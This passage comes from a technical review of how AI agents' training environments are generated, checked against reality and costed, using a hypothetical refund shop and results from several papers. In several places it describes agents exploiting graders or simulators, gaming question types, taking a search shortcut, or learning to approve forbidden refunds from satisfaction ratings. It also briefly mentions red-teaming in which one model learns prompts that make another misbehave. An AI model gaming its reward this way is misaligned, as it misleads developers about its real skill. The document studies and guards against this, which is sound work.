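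### Loss of variety

A reward based on the agent's success rate measures only how difficult a task is. A generator can earn the maximum reward with a hundred versions of the same request, so it has no incentive to write about anything else. This lack of variety is a problem because an agent can overfit to a narrow set of environments, as the smallest model in the Agent World Model study did when it trained on only ten.

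One of GenEnv's rules could speed up the narrowing. When updating the generator, GenEnv ignores batches whose success rate is more than 10 percentage points from the target. At the start, the agent solved 14 per cent of tasks on average, so at most about a third of equally sized batches could have reached the 40 per cent needed to count. The generator was therefore learning from an unrepresentative part of its output. GenEnv also limits how far each update can move the generator from its original model, which should slow the narrowing.

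In the refund shop, the generator would drop ordinary tasks first. An agent soon learns to tell customers where their parcels are, so the generator would stop getting any reward for those requests, although they might make up most of the shop's real work. GenEnv keeps valid attempts from earlier rounds and continues to train the agent on them, which partly protects it against forgetting how to handle such requests.

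Acikgoz and colleagues explain that a generator told only to produce diverse tasks tends to fall back on a few likely patterns, and they designed the specifications to prevent this narrowing. A similar problem arises in safety research, where one model learns to write prompts that make another misbehave. Zong and colleagues describe a method that makes attacks stop working once they have been found, so the attacker looks for new kinds instead of repeating a few.

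*OMNI-EPIC* generated a narrower range of tasks without its check for whether tasks were interesting, but that experiment doesn't show what happens when a generator adapts to a learning agent.

The evidence from Tool-R0 is more reassuring. Acikgoz and colleagues compared the text of several training sets with the text of the five benchmarks. Tool-R0's tasks were the most similar to the benchmarks on average and covered them most evenly, although the system had never seen them. But benchmarks are only a stand-in for real requests, and comparing finished datasets doesn't show whether variety shrinks from one round to the next.

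When Acikgoz and colleagues continued training for five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third, then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had reached the limits of what they knew, but a shrinking range of tasks or a growing share of broken ones could also cause a plateau. Counting the kinds of task in each round and having people check a sample would help distinguish these explanations.

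### Errors that the models share

Tool-R0's generator and solver start as copies of the same model, and the solver helps check the generator's answers. The two can agree on a mistake, as can happen when one model writes both a reference solution and its grader. The system then treats their agreement as a sign of quality and trains on the error. GenEnv's generator and agent also start from the same model, and the generator supplies the means of grading.

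In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a paper on robots controlled by code, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that rising scores may come from exploiting the reward instead of from skills that transfer. They see this risk when a system optimises the agent, the source of its rewards and its scorer together, or trains them on the same data. They add that a critic built from the same model would confirm its own errors, so they want a verifier for their robot that is independent of the model. This is a sound argument for separating the roles, but they don't measure how often such errors occur.

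Tool-R0's ablation with one shared model tests whether one set of parameters can learn both to generate tasks and to solve them. It doesn't measure the effect of shared false beliefs, because two separate copies can still start with the same ones, and the version with separate copies is the one that scored well. The solver's ratings of whether each task made sense stayed near the middle of the scale as difficulty rose. Acikgoz and colleagues take this as evidence that the harder tasks remained valid, although the solver was itself the model being trained.

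Using a model from another company would reduce the problem but not remove it. In Liu, Hui and colleagues' test, the three models made a shared error when they wrongly rejected the same wildlife sightings, though this was in a single call and not in a training loop. To find out how much shared errors matter, researchers could have people check the tasks on which the generator and solver agree, and repeat the check after each round. If the share of wrong answers rose while agreement stayed high, the loop would be reinforcing its own mistakes.

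Contact with a real environment can correct some of these beliefs. *AgentEvolver* explores first and writes tasks afterwards, reversing the usual order. A language model tries out actions in the environment where the agent will train, and another step turns the record into a request with a reference solution. An agent then replays the solution to check that it works. This makes mistaken beliefs about what a tool does less likely to persist, because the record contains what the tool did. But exploring the environment doesn't show which requests people make. For that, *AgentEvolver* has users describe the difficulty and style of the tasks they want, which depends on the users knowing what the agent will face.

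### Building exercises from failures in the target environment

A generator can also start from the agent's failures in its target environment. *TRACE*, by Kang, Suresh and colleagues, first lets the agent attempt tasks there. A language model then compares the successes with the failures and lists the skills the agent seems to lack. *TRACE* keeps a skill if the agent lacked it in at least 10 per cent of the failures and the agent's error rate on it was at least 20 percentage points higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. The second condition helps to exclude weaknesses that have little to do with the outcome.

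The analysis identified four skills on τ²-bench, which simulates an airline and a shop. In one failed attempt, the agent sent a refund to a customer's gift card instead of the credit card used for the order. In another, it cancelled the first of two reservations but not the second. It also cancelled a flight against the airline's policy. When Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times, three of the skills appeared every time and the fourth eight times.

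A language model then writes a practice environment for each skill, with new customers and records but the target's tools, data format and policies. A program grades most of the work by comparing the final database with the correct one. Reusing the target's tools and policies prevents one kind of drift, because the agent can't get used to tools or rules that the target lacks. But the exercises deliberately concentrate on the agent's weaknesses, so how often each skill is needed still differs from the target. The instructions for writing the exercises also ask for tasks that the agent solves about 30 to 60 per cent of the time, so an ambiguous exercise can look suitable here too.

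The agent learns each skill in a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters. For each new task, the original model chooses which adapter, if any, to switch on. The table gives the share of τ²-bench's 164 airline and retail tasks that the agent solved.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in the target environment | 37.8% |
| Agent World Model's general environments | 38.4% |
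| TRACE's exercises for one skill | 40.3% |
| TRACE's exercises for all four skills, one adapter | 40.9% |
| TRACE's exercises for all four skills, separate adapters | 47.0% |

The agent trained with the full method solved 14 more tasks than the one trained in Agent World Model's environments, but much of this gain came from the separate adapters. With a single adapter, the targeted exercises led by only 2.5 points, or four tasks, which could easily be chance. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for targeted environments alone. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use on a simulated phone, the agent completed 26 of 129 tasks perfectly after training with the full method, compared with 20 after training in Agent World Model's environments and 19 before training.

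Kang and colleagues also don't report separating the tasks they used for the diagnosis from those they used for the final test, so some of the gain may come from fitting the exercises to that benchmark. Reinforcement learning in the target environment had a similar advantage, but Agent World Model didn't, so the comparison with Agent World Model is less even.

TRACE depends on the target's grader to tell success from failure. If that grader ignores missing confirmations, as τ-bench's original one does, they would be about as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. TRACE would then discard them in its analysis and never generate an exercise to correct them.

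## Testing a training world against reality and correcting it

Confirming that every refund task can be completed doesn't show whether the tasks resemble the real shop's work. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but that research on measuring its fidelity has lagged behind. The available tests differ greatly in cost. Those that need only existing records are a sensible place to start, because they can reveal a fault before anyone pays for training or for trials with real customers.

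### Comparing tasks with the support log

The cheapest test is to label a few hundred real requests by type, label the training tasks in the same way, and compare the shares. Suppose the refund shop's figures look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Type of request | Share of real requests | Share of training tasks | Agent's success in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 40% | 20% | 95% |
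| Returns and exchanges | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| Complaints | 30% | 10% | 40% |

A standard measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance,

$$d(P, \overline{P}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - \overline{P}_i|$$

which is 40 per cent here. In other words, 40 per cent of the training tasks would have to change type to match the log.

The agent's overall score in the copy is 82.5 per cent. Weighting its success rate on each type of request by that type's share in the real shop gives 75.5 per cent. If the agent resolves only 65 per cent of requests in the real shop, the sim-to-real gap is 17.5 points, and the different mix of requests accounts for 7 of them. The remaining 10.5 points have another cause. For example, the real tools may respond differently, or real complaints may be harder than simulated ones.

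Labelling takes someone a few days. It works less well for rare requests. If a type of request makes up 2 per cent of the log, a sample of 400 will contain about eight cases of it, so the estimate of its share could easily be off by half. Once the builder knows the real shares, they can easily change the mix of tasks. If a curriculum chooses the tasks, a method like SAMPLR can correct what the agent learns about hidden facts.

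### Replaying recorded actions

The next test checks whether the copy responds as the real system did. The builder loads the copy with the records as they stood before a real refund, repeats the employee's action, and compares the result with what happened. The comparison should cover the records as well as the reply, since EnvSimBench found that simulators often give the right reply and get the records wrong. Resetting the copy to the recorded state before each action keeps one early error from making every later response look wrong.

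In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built copies of websites to train Microsoft's browser agents. They recorded people using a real application and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote a working copy with its own database. The first version usually had buttons that did nothing and missed unusual cases. People reviewed it and sent it back for repairs, typically three to five times, until its visible behaviour matched the recordings. Builders using this method should set aside some recordings for testing, because a copy revised to match a recording will pass a replay of it.

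Even if 300 replayed actions produce no mismatches, the true error rate could be as high as 1 per cent, and at that rate an episode of 20 actions has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Agents in training also try things that no employee has ever done, so replaying recordings can't test how the training world responds to them.

### Replacing simulated customers with people

Replay doesn't work for conversations, because a customer's next message depends on what the agent just wrote. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes a test in which 451 people played the customers in τ-bench's tasks, with three people attempting each task. The researchers compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts.

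The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach instead of objecting as a person would have. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

To measure the effect on success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

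where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. Grouping prevents errors from cancelling out. If simulated customers raised success by 20 points on easy tasks and lowered it by 20 on an equal number of hard ones, the averages would match, but this measure would be 0.20.

GPT-4o came closest to people, with a difference of 0.096. That is almost as close as possible, since different groups of people differed from one another by 0.081. GPT-5.1 was much further off, at 0.172, but it scored higher on the study's overall index, which also covers conversational style and how customers rate the agent. On that index, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 out of 100, GPT-4o 71.2 and people 92.7. A builder who needs realistic success rates should therefore choose a simulator by this difference from people,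 not by the overall index.

Simulated customers are even less reliable as judges. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55 per cent of the rating scale. The people in this study also only approximated real customers, since they were paid participants following a script and had no money at stake. People who have lost a parcel are probably less patient.

### Checking whether the ranking carries over

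A simulator that gives every agent too high a score can still help a developer choose between agents, as long as it puts them in the right order. To test this, the developer runs several agents in both the copy and the real system and compares them in pairs. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both places and $D$ pairs in the opposite order, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

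which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. OpenAI's robot hand supplied one reversed pair, since the agent with hand-set ranges was slightly ahead in simulation but far behind on the robot.

Awadallah and colleagues' results allow a small comparison between synthetic and live websites. An older 7-billion-parameter agent scored 18.8 per cent on the synthetic sites and 34.1 per cent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. The new 9-billion-parameter agent scored 71.8 and 63.4 per cent, and the GPT-5.4 agent that taught it scored 79.4 and 83.4 per cent. The agents rank in the same order on both, but two rankings of three agents would match by chance one time in six, and these three differ so much that almost any sensible test would rank them this way.

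It is more useful to compare agents with similar scores, especially successive versions from one training run, because a developer has to choose between them. The comparison requires real trials of every agent but no extra training. The developer should also repeat it from time to time, because an agent that has learned to exploit the simulator will rank too high in simulation.

### Training in copies and testing on live sites

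The most direct test is to train an agent in the copy and measure it on real tasks it hasn't practised. Awadallah and colleagues did this with agents that operate a browser from screenshots. The agents learned by imitating successful attempts by the GPT-5.4 agent, without reinforcement learning.

The researchers first tested the 9-billion-parameter agent on new tasks in six synthetic sites, including an email service, a calendar and a streaming service. It scored 71.8 per cent, close to its teacher's 79.4, so the tasks were learnable and the agent had picked up most of the teacher's skill. The score doesn't show how realistic the sites were, because both agents worked in the same synthetic sites.

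The researchers built copies of four real websites, which they chose at random from the WebVoyager benchmark. They trained one model on a small amount of material from unrelated sites and another on the same material plus attempts made in the four copies. They then tested both models on the live sites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
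|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sites only | 87.5 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Plus copies of the four sites | 92.5 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Full Fara-1.5 training | 96.7 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.8 |

Scores rose on all four sites, even though the live versions had advertisements, delays and different layouts. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 tasks, which would mean the copies helped the model solve about 15 more. Awadallah and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. If the two scores are treated as independent samples of 150 tasks, the gain is between 1 and 19 points, before allowing for chance differences between training runs.

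The model that trained in the copies also had more training material, so some of its gain could have come from extra practice at using websites in general. A stricter control would have been a model trained on the same number of attempts in copies of other sites.

Four sites are enough to show that skills learned on this kind of copy can carry over to a live site, but too few to give a reliable average gain for websites in general or to show which features of a copy matter. They also don't cover the tasks for which copies are most valuable, those that need a login or can't be undone, such as sending an email. Awadallah and colleagues built their six synthetic sites for such tasks, while the tasks on the four live sites could be done safely on the open web. Checking the email copy in the same way would require test accounts on a real email service.

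### Finding the part at fault

When an agent does worse in reality, the builder needs to know what to repair. Liu and colleagues divide the gap into observation, action, transition and reward. *AgentRobustBench* measures how sensitive agents are to each, using 199 tool-use tasks and 22 kinds of fault, all taken from bug reports or published studies. Across 21 models, the average losses of accuracy were very uneven:

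| Gap | Example of a fault | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The request contains typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The first tool call times out | About 30 points |
| Reward | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |

These figures don't show the losses to expect in use, because the benchmark makes the first call fail in every transition test. If only 2 per cent of first calls fail in the real shop, a 30-point loss shrinks to 0.6 points overall. A misleading tool name, by contrast, is present on every request. The small loss for observation applies only to typing errors and rewording in English. In the multilingual tests that Liu and colleagues cite, Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent when the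 requests were in Chinese.

To locate a fault in the refund shop, the builder can put one real element at a time into the copy:

- For observation, replace the generated messages with customers' real ones.
- For action, load the company's full list of tools, including outdated ones and near-duplicates.
- For transition, add the delays and errors that appear in the logs.
- For reward, have experienced employees regrade episodes that the agent has already completed.

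If one of these changes lowers the agent's score to roughly its real-world level, the changed part probably causes most of the gap. Regrading is a good place to start because it needs no new episodes. The score drops from separate changes may not add up to the whole gap, because problems can make each other worse. For example, a vague request does more harm when two tools look alike.

Training with such faults helps somewhat. *AgentRobustBench* compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one trained on clean tasks and one on tasks with observation, action and reward faults. Both solved about 64 per cent of clean tasks, but the second solved 46.3 per cent of faulty tasks, compared with 40.4 per cent for the first. The second also coped better with failed calls, which its training didn't include. Its score fell by 23 points instead of 32. The researchers think it had learned to keep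 trying. Of the tasks it still failed after an error, it gave up on 34 per cent without making another call, compared with 47 per cent for the first model.

### Fitting a simulator to measurements

If the fault lies in a physics simulator's transitions, the builder can measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match. Suppose a robot pushes a box across a table and releases it at a speed $v$ of 1 metre per second. Friction stops it after a distance of

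$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu$ set to 0.5, the simulated box stops after 10 centimetres. If the real one slides for 17, the builder should lower $\mu$ to 0.30.

A real robot has dozens of such parameters, which all affect its movements at once, so a program has to search for them. *AgentRobustBench* cites work by Chebotar and colleagues from 2019 as an example of using real attempts to adjust a simulator during training. A loop of this kind works as follows:

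1. The agent trains in simulation, with parameters drawn from the current ranges.
2. It makes a few attempts on the real robot while sensors record the movements.
3. The program runs the same agent in simulation under many settings $\theta$ and compares each simulated path with the recorded one, for example by adding up the squared distances $\sum_t \lVert x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\rVert^2$.
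4. It moves the ranges part of the way towards the settings that match best.
5. The agent trains again with the new ranges and returns to the robot.

The loop needs repeating for the same reason as the tests of a translated environment: a better agent reaches new situations.

Fitting can't recover a parameter that doesn't affect the measurements. The box's mass doesn't appear in the formula for $d$, so these pushes can't reveal it, although it will matter when the robot lifts the box. A fitted value can also hide another error. If the table slopes down by 2 degrees in the direction of the push, the true friction is about 0.335, but a simulator with a level table and a value of 0.30 will reproduce every downhill push perfectly. It will then predict that the box slides 17 centimetres uphill, when it really stops after 14. Holding back some measurements of a different kind, such as pushes in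 other directions, makes it possible to catch this error. Each round takes robot time, wears the hardware and requires another period of training.

Sometimes no setting of the parameters matches reality. Liu and colleagues describe methods that learn to correct simulated transitions to match real ones. They suggest doing the same for software, by changing a clean simulated reply into the kind of partial or failed reply a real service would give, but they have not tested this. In the refund shop, a builder could get part of the benefit by setting each tool's delay and failure rate from the logs.

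### Building from real tool descriptions

Builders often have no access to the systems their agents will eventually use. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds environments from public material instead. It takes their themes from the published specifications of real tool servers, collections of tool documentation, and companies' product requirement documents. For each theme, a language model searches the web for relevant data, organises it into a database, and expands the database over several rounds. A coding agent then writes the tools and their tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

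The system creates tasks in two ways. In the first, it follows a random path through a network of tools, favouring steps where one tool needs another's output. A language model then writes a request that this sequence of tools would answer. In the second, a model writes both a request and a program that solves it, which allows for loops and conditions. The system keeps a task only if a test agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

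Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, first to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. The table compares them with the 8-billion-parameter model before this training and with models trained in two collections described earlier, EnvScaler and Agent World Model (a separate project with a similar name). MCP-Mark tests how well models use tools such as file systems, databases and GitHub.

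| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B, untrained | 2.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| Agent World Model, 8B | 2.4 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
| EnvScaler, 8B | 5.6 | 47.6 | 37.9 |
| Agent-World, 8B | 8.9 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Agent-World, 14B | 13.3 | 55.8 | 60.9 |

The last two τ²-bench figures are averages of the published airline, retail and telecom scores, as for the other models. Dong and colleagues report 61.8 and 65.4, which are roughly the averages without the airline scores. Agent-World has a clear lead with either set of figures.

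Agent-World's training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's MCP-Mark scores mostly on file tasks, from 3.3 to 16.6 per cent, and database tasks, from 9.5 to 38.1 per cent. The model's score stayed at 4.4 per cent on GitHub tasks and reached only about 4 per cent on Notion tasks and on browser tasks. This may be because Agent-World's training environments consist largely of files and databases.

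Dong and colleagues trained models on different numbers of environments and averaged four of the test scores. The average rose from 18.4 with no environments to 38.5 with all 1,978, and most of the increase came before 500. The model with no environments was the untrained one, so some of the increase comes from training itself rather than from adding environments.

In another experiment, a language model examined the agent's failures on new tasks and wrote guidelines for generating more practice on its weaknesses. Two rounds raised the larger model's score on database tasks from 29.5 to 38.1. The same procedure raised the EnvScaler model's score from 9.5 to 15.1, so it doesn't depend on starting with Agent-World. Neither case had a control trained for equally long on ordinary new tasks. The failures also occurred in generated environments, so examining them can't reveal that an environment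 is unrealistic.

Dong and colleagues don't compare their environments with otherwise similar ones based on invented tools and data, which is the most relevant comparison for a builder. The imitation stage, the difficulty of the tasks or the number of environments might explain the results just as well as the real sources do.

Real descriptions can make an agent's observations and actions more realistic, because the names, fields and data resemble those it will meet. They help much less with transitions. A specification may list the inputs of a refund tool but omit that the shop rejects returns after 21 days, so the model writing the code has to guess. The quality check is also lenient, since a tool only has to pass more than half of its own tests. And a random path through the tools doesn't show how often customers make each request. A builder with even a few recordings from the real system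 should replay them in an environment made this way.

### Adding real episodes and keeping them current

Developers can also mix episodes from real environments into the training data. In Fara-1.5's final mix, 60.0 per cent of the examples came from live websites and 12.8 per cent from synthetic ones, while the rest covered skills such as filling in forms. Awadallah and colleagues tried different proportions and chose the mix that gave the best results, but they don't report how scores changed with the share of live-website examples.

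Mixing puts a ceiling on drift. If a share $\lambda$ of the training tasks always comes from the target distribution and the rest from a generator whose distribution is $Q_k$ after $k$ rounds, then

$$d(P_k, \overline{P}) = (1 - \lambda)\,d(Q_k, \overline{P}) \le 1 - \lambda$$

If 60 per cent of the tasks are real, the distance from reality cannot exceed 40 per cent, however strange the generated tasks become. The generated tasks can still go wrong, and an adaptive curriculum would break the guarantee if it could stop choosing the real ones.

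The guarantee also requires a representative sample of real tasks, which is hard to get. On live sites, Awadallah and colleagues barred the agent from creating accounts, making purchases or posting messages. They discarded attempts that moved toward any of these actions, along with attempts that a model judged unsuccessful or inefficient. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude much of what a real user might want. An earlier version of the pipeline cost about $1 per task. Grading is also less certain than in a copy of a site, because developers can't check a live site's database and must rely on a model's judgement of the screenshots.

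Real material goes out of date. Tasks on live websites can stop making sense when a date passes or a page changes, and Awadallah and colleagues revised 270 tasks in one of their benchmarks to replace old dates and clarify the wording. For the refund shop, it would be sensible to rerun the replay test on recent recordings after every software update, and to compare the mix of requests again about once a month. When the test tasks change, the developer should run the previous agent on the new set too. Otherwise a drop in the score could mean either a worse agent or a harder test. Updating the material takes staff time for as long as the agent is in use, and it can't add situations that nobody has recorded yet.

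### Training on real use

An agent can also learn from its work with real customers. This removes the differences between the simulated shop and the real one, but mistakes have real consequences. If the agent handles 10,000 refund requests while it learns and wrongly pays $40 on 5 per cent of them, the shop loses $20,000, not counting the customers it wrongly refuses.

The method suits work where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. For instance, the agent could answer questions about parcels on its own but only draft refund decisions for an employee to approve. Liu and colleagues mention action shielding, in which a separate program blocks invalid or unsafe actions before they take effect. Approval and shielding both reduce what the agent can learn, because it never sees the results of the actions they stop.

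Live training is also less efficient, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and a real customer will go through a return only once. A copy can start 16 attempts from the same records. The developer could use live cases to choose which tasks the agent practises in the copy. This would keep most of the repeated attempts, but the agent would again be training on the copy's errors.

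Real use doesn't supply a perfect grader either. In the study with 451 people, τ-bench's database check had little connection with customers' ratings of the service. An agent trained on satisfaction ratings alone might learn to approve refunds that the shop's policy forbids. If the agent refuses an honest customer and the customer gives up, the shop may never find out.

### Warning signs

The most important warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while success on real tasks stays flat. The agent may be learning to exploit the grader, adapting to features that exist only in the training environment, or practising tasks that are rare in real use. Developers need to test successive versions of the agent on the same held-out real tasks throughout training to detect this.

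The real-world test needs enough tasks to detect an improvement. At a success rate of around 70 per cent, the difference between two versions tested on separate samples of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a real improvement could easily go undetected. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin is about 4 points. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces it further.

A similar pattern can appear between models of different sizes. In *AgentRobustBench*, the LoopTool model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.4 per cent of clean tasks, and the one with 32 billion solved 77.9 per cent. When the first tool call failed, the smaller model solved 41.8 per cent and the larger one 38.3 per cent. With only 199 clean tasks, neither difference is conclusive on its own. But in all three model families that the benchmark compares from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the largest model scored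 higher on clean tasks than the smallest, while the losses from failed calls and misleading tool information did not reliably shrink. A developer who looked only at the clean scores would overestimate the improvement.

Other signs are cheaper to watch for:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds more with simulated customers than with people | The simulated customers are too cooperative | Have people play the customers in a sample of tasks |
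| The agent often uses an action that employees rarely take | The copy has a shortcut or the grader has a loophole | Replay those actions in a test account on the real system |
| Reviewers can easily tell simulated episodes from real ones | The data or messages are too tidy | Ask the reviewers what gave the episodes away |
| The replay test gets worse although the copy hasn't changed | The real system has changed | Compare the mismatches with recent software updates |
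| Real scores improve on only one kind of work | The training tasks cover too little | Compare the mix of tasks with the log again |

When an agent's scores in training and in the real world diverge, reading its real failures usually helps more than generating more tasks. If the same mistake earns a high score in the training environment, the grader needs fixing. If the agent never had the chance to make that mistake in training, the environment is missing some part of the real world.

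## Choosing what people specify and what is generated

Adding every missing piece of the real world to a training environment would be expensive, and some pieces make little difference to what an agent learns. A builder should therefore decide where realism is needed before choosing whether to specify it by hand or generate it. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to learn the shop's own tools and return policy, but it may not need to practise on real customers and products. The clearest evidence on this comes from agents that search for information.

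### Training on people who don't exist

The worlds of *PhantomEnvironments* contain 1,000 invented people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies. A program writes an article about each person from a template, then generates questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" To answer, the agent has to search for one person after another, through chains of up to seven links.

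The researchers trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions: the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. They also trained each model on 55,000 questions about the real world, based on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, using the same training algorithm and search software. They tested the models on six benchmarks that require combining facts from several articles. The scores for Qwen2.5-3B below come from one of its two training runs and include partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

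| Benchmark | Before training | Fictional questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| SynthWorlds, real facts | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| SynthWorlds, invented facts | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 |

The first three benchmarks use the same 2018 Wikipedia as the real training questions, some of which came from HotpotQA itself. Real training scored higher on these three, averaging 56.7 to fictional training's 52.2 over both runs. Fictional training scored higher on the other three benchmarks, which are newer, by 32.8 to 28.0 in the run shown.

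The researchers conclude that training on fictional data transfers better to newer benchmarks than training on real data, but about two thirds of its lead comes from the version of SynthWorlds with invented facts. On the version with real facts, the results are too close to separate. FRAMES is the only benchmark about the real world where fictional data clearly did better. The larger Qwen model shows a similar pattern. For Llama and Phi, real data stayed ahead on the newer benchmarks, although by less than on the older ones.

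The two versions of SynthWorlds have matching questions with different names, so the difference between an agent's scores on them shows how much it benefits from memorised facts. For Qwen2.5-3B, this advantage was 8 points before training, 11 after training on real questions and 0 after training on fiction. As in the Qwen Team's fictional worlds, an agent trained on fiction could not earn its reward from memory. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the agent apparently kept its facts but relied on them less. The effect depends on the model. In the published scores, Llama's advantage fell from 4.8 points to 3.8 after fictional training, while Phi's rose from 7.0 to 8.4.

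### A question type that taught a shortcut

Adding comparisons to the questions, such as which of two people is older, improved the agents' performance on comparison questions in real benchmarks but helped little elsewhere. Adding conditions, such as "whose hobby is reading", made transfer worse.

A date of birth or rare hobby narrows the search so much that the agent can paste the whole question into the search tool and get the right article. This worked in training, and the agent kept doing it with real questions. When asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", it searched for the full question, tried five near-copies of it and gave the wrong song. An agent trained on questions without the added conditions first searched for the performer, Julian Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude".

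A question about a real person with a rare hobby would allow the same shortcut, so the fictional content did not cause this failure. A builder can detect the shortcut by reading the agent's searches, but the training score alone would look good.

Besides writing the rules, people removed "how many" questions because agents could easily game them, and gave the agent a search tool that works as it would with real articles. The experiment therefore tests whether content has to be realistic, but not whether an environment can do without human design.

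In the refund shop, invented customers and products would probably be good enough, as long as the tools behave like the real ones. The builder could change the return period from one level to the next, so that the agent has to read the policy each time. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because the models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters and only searched articles, without changing any records.

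### Where realism matters more

Training environments seem to need to match an agent's harness, the software around it, more closely than they match the content. *SKT* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate recorded work in two harnesses, OpenCode and DeepAgents. In OpenCode, the model scored 5.8 on the SkillsBench benchmark before training, 15.8 after imitating OpenCode recordings and 11.6 after imitating DeepAgents recordings. The DeepAgents recordings thus produced 58 per cent of the gain that the OpenCode recordings did. When the model was tested in DeepAgents instead, the OpenCode recordings produced 50 per cent of the gain that the DeepAgents recordings did. A builder who trains an agent in one harness and deploys it in another may lose a similar share of the benefit.

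Physical tasks differ in how much real-world data they need. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), legged robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely walk in the real world without further training, provided the simulation randomises the physics and uses learned models of the motors. Robots that handle objects usually need some real data, because contact, deformation and vision differ between simulation and reality. The survey lists three uses for that data: training the robot, calibrating the simulator, and checking both the simulator and the trained robot. Real recordings are scarce, and a builder who uses them all for training has none left to check whether the training worked.

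The type of work can matter more than whether the tasks are real. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports substantial gains on several agent benchmarks from reinforcement learning on generated tasks alone. A related model trained only on search and coding did not improve on those benchmarks. This suggests that training on generated tasks close to the target work helps more than training on a different type of work. It doesn't show that generated tasks are better than real ones, because the two models' tasks differed in type as well as source.

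*From Word to World* (2025) compares real and simulated episodes more evenly. One agent collected 1,000 successful episodes in a real environment and 1,000 in a learned simulator, and the researchers trained models to imitate each set. They conclude that the simulated episodes are competitive with the real ones. Equal numbers are a demanding test, because a developer can usually generate many more simulated episodes than real ones.

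Developers can also train agents on generated practice first and then in real environments. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports that agents trained in this order performed over 40 per cent better than agents trained from scratch in real environments, while using less than 10 per cent as much real data. This order suits tasks where real episodes are slow or risky.

### The cost of a sound task

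Once a developer knows how realistic the tasks have to be, it must decide whether to pay people to write them. Suppose it starts with 1,000 tasks and spends $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, as Erdil and colleagues projected. Assume also that 5 per cent of hand-made tasks and 40 per cent of generated ones are faulty.

1. Hand-made tasks at $1,000 each cost $1 million to buy and $2.4 million to train on. Dividing $3.4 million by the 950 sound tasks gives about $3,580 per sound task.
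2. Generated tasks at $5 each cost $5,000 to produce and $2.4 million to train on. Only 600 are sound, so each sound task costs about $4,010.
3. If people screen the generated tasks for $100 each and catch every fault, producing and screening them costs $105,000. The developer trains only on the 600 sound tasks, for $1.44 million. The total of $1.545 million comes to $2,575 per sound task.

In general, if a task costs $c$ to obtain, $s$ to screen and $K$ to train on, and a share $f$ of tasks is faulty, the cost per sound task is

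$$\frac{c+K}{1-f}$$

without screening and

$$\frac{c+s}{1-f}+K$$

with perfect screening. Screening helps because the developer no longer pays $K$ for tasks that teach nothing.

The order depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption changed | Hand-made | Generated | Generated and screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,580 | $4,010 | $2,575 |
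| Hand-made tasks cost $200 | $2,735 | $4,010 | $2,575 |
| Computing costs $800 per task | $1,895 | $1,340 | $975 |
| 13% of generated tasks are faulty | $3,580 | $2,765 | $2,520 |
| 30% of hand-made tasks are faulty | $4,855 | $4,010 | $2,575 |
| Screening catches half of the faults | $3,580 | $4,010 | $3,375 |

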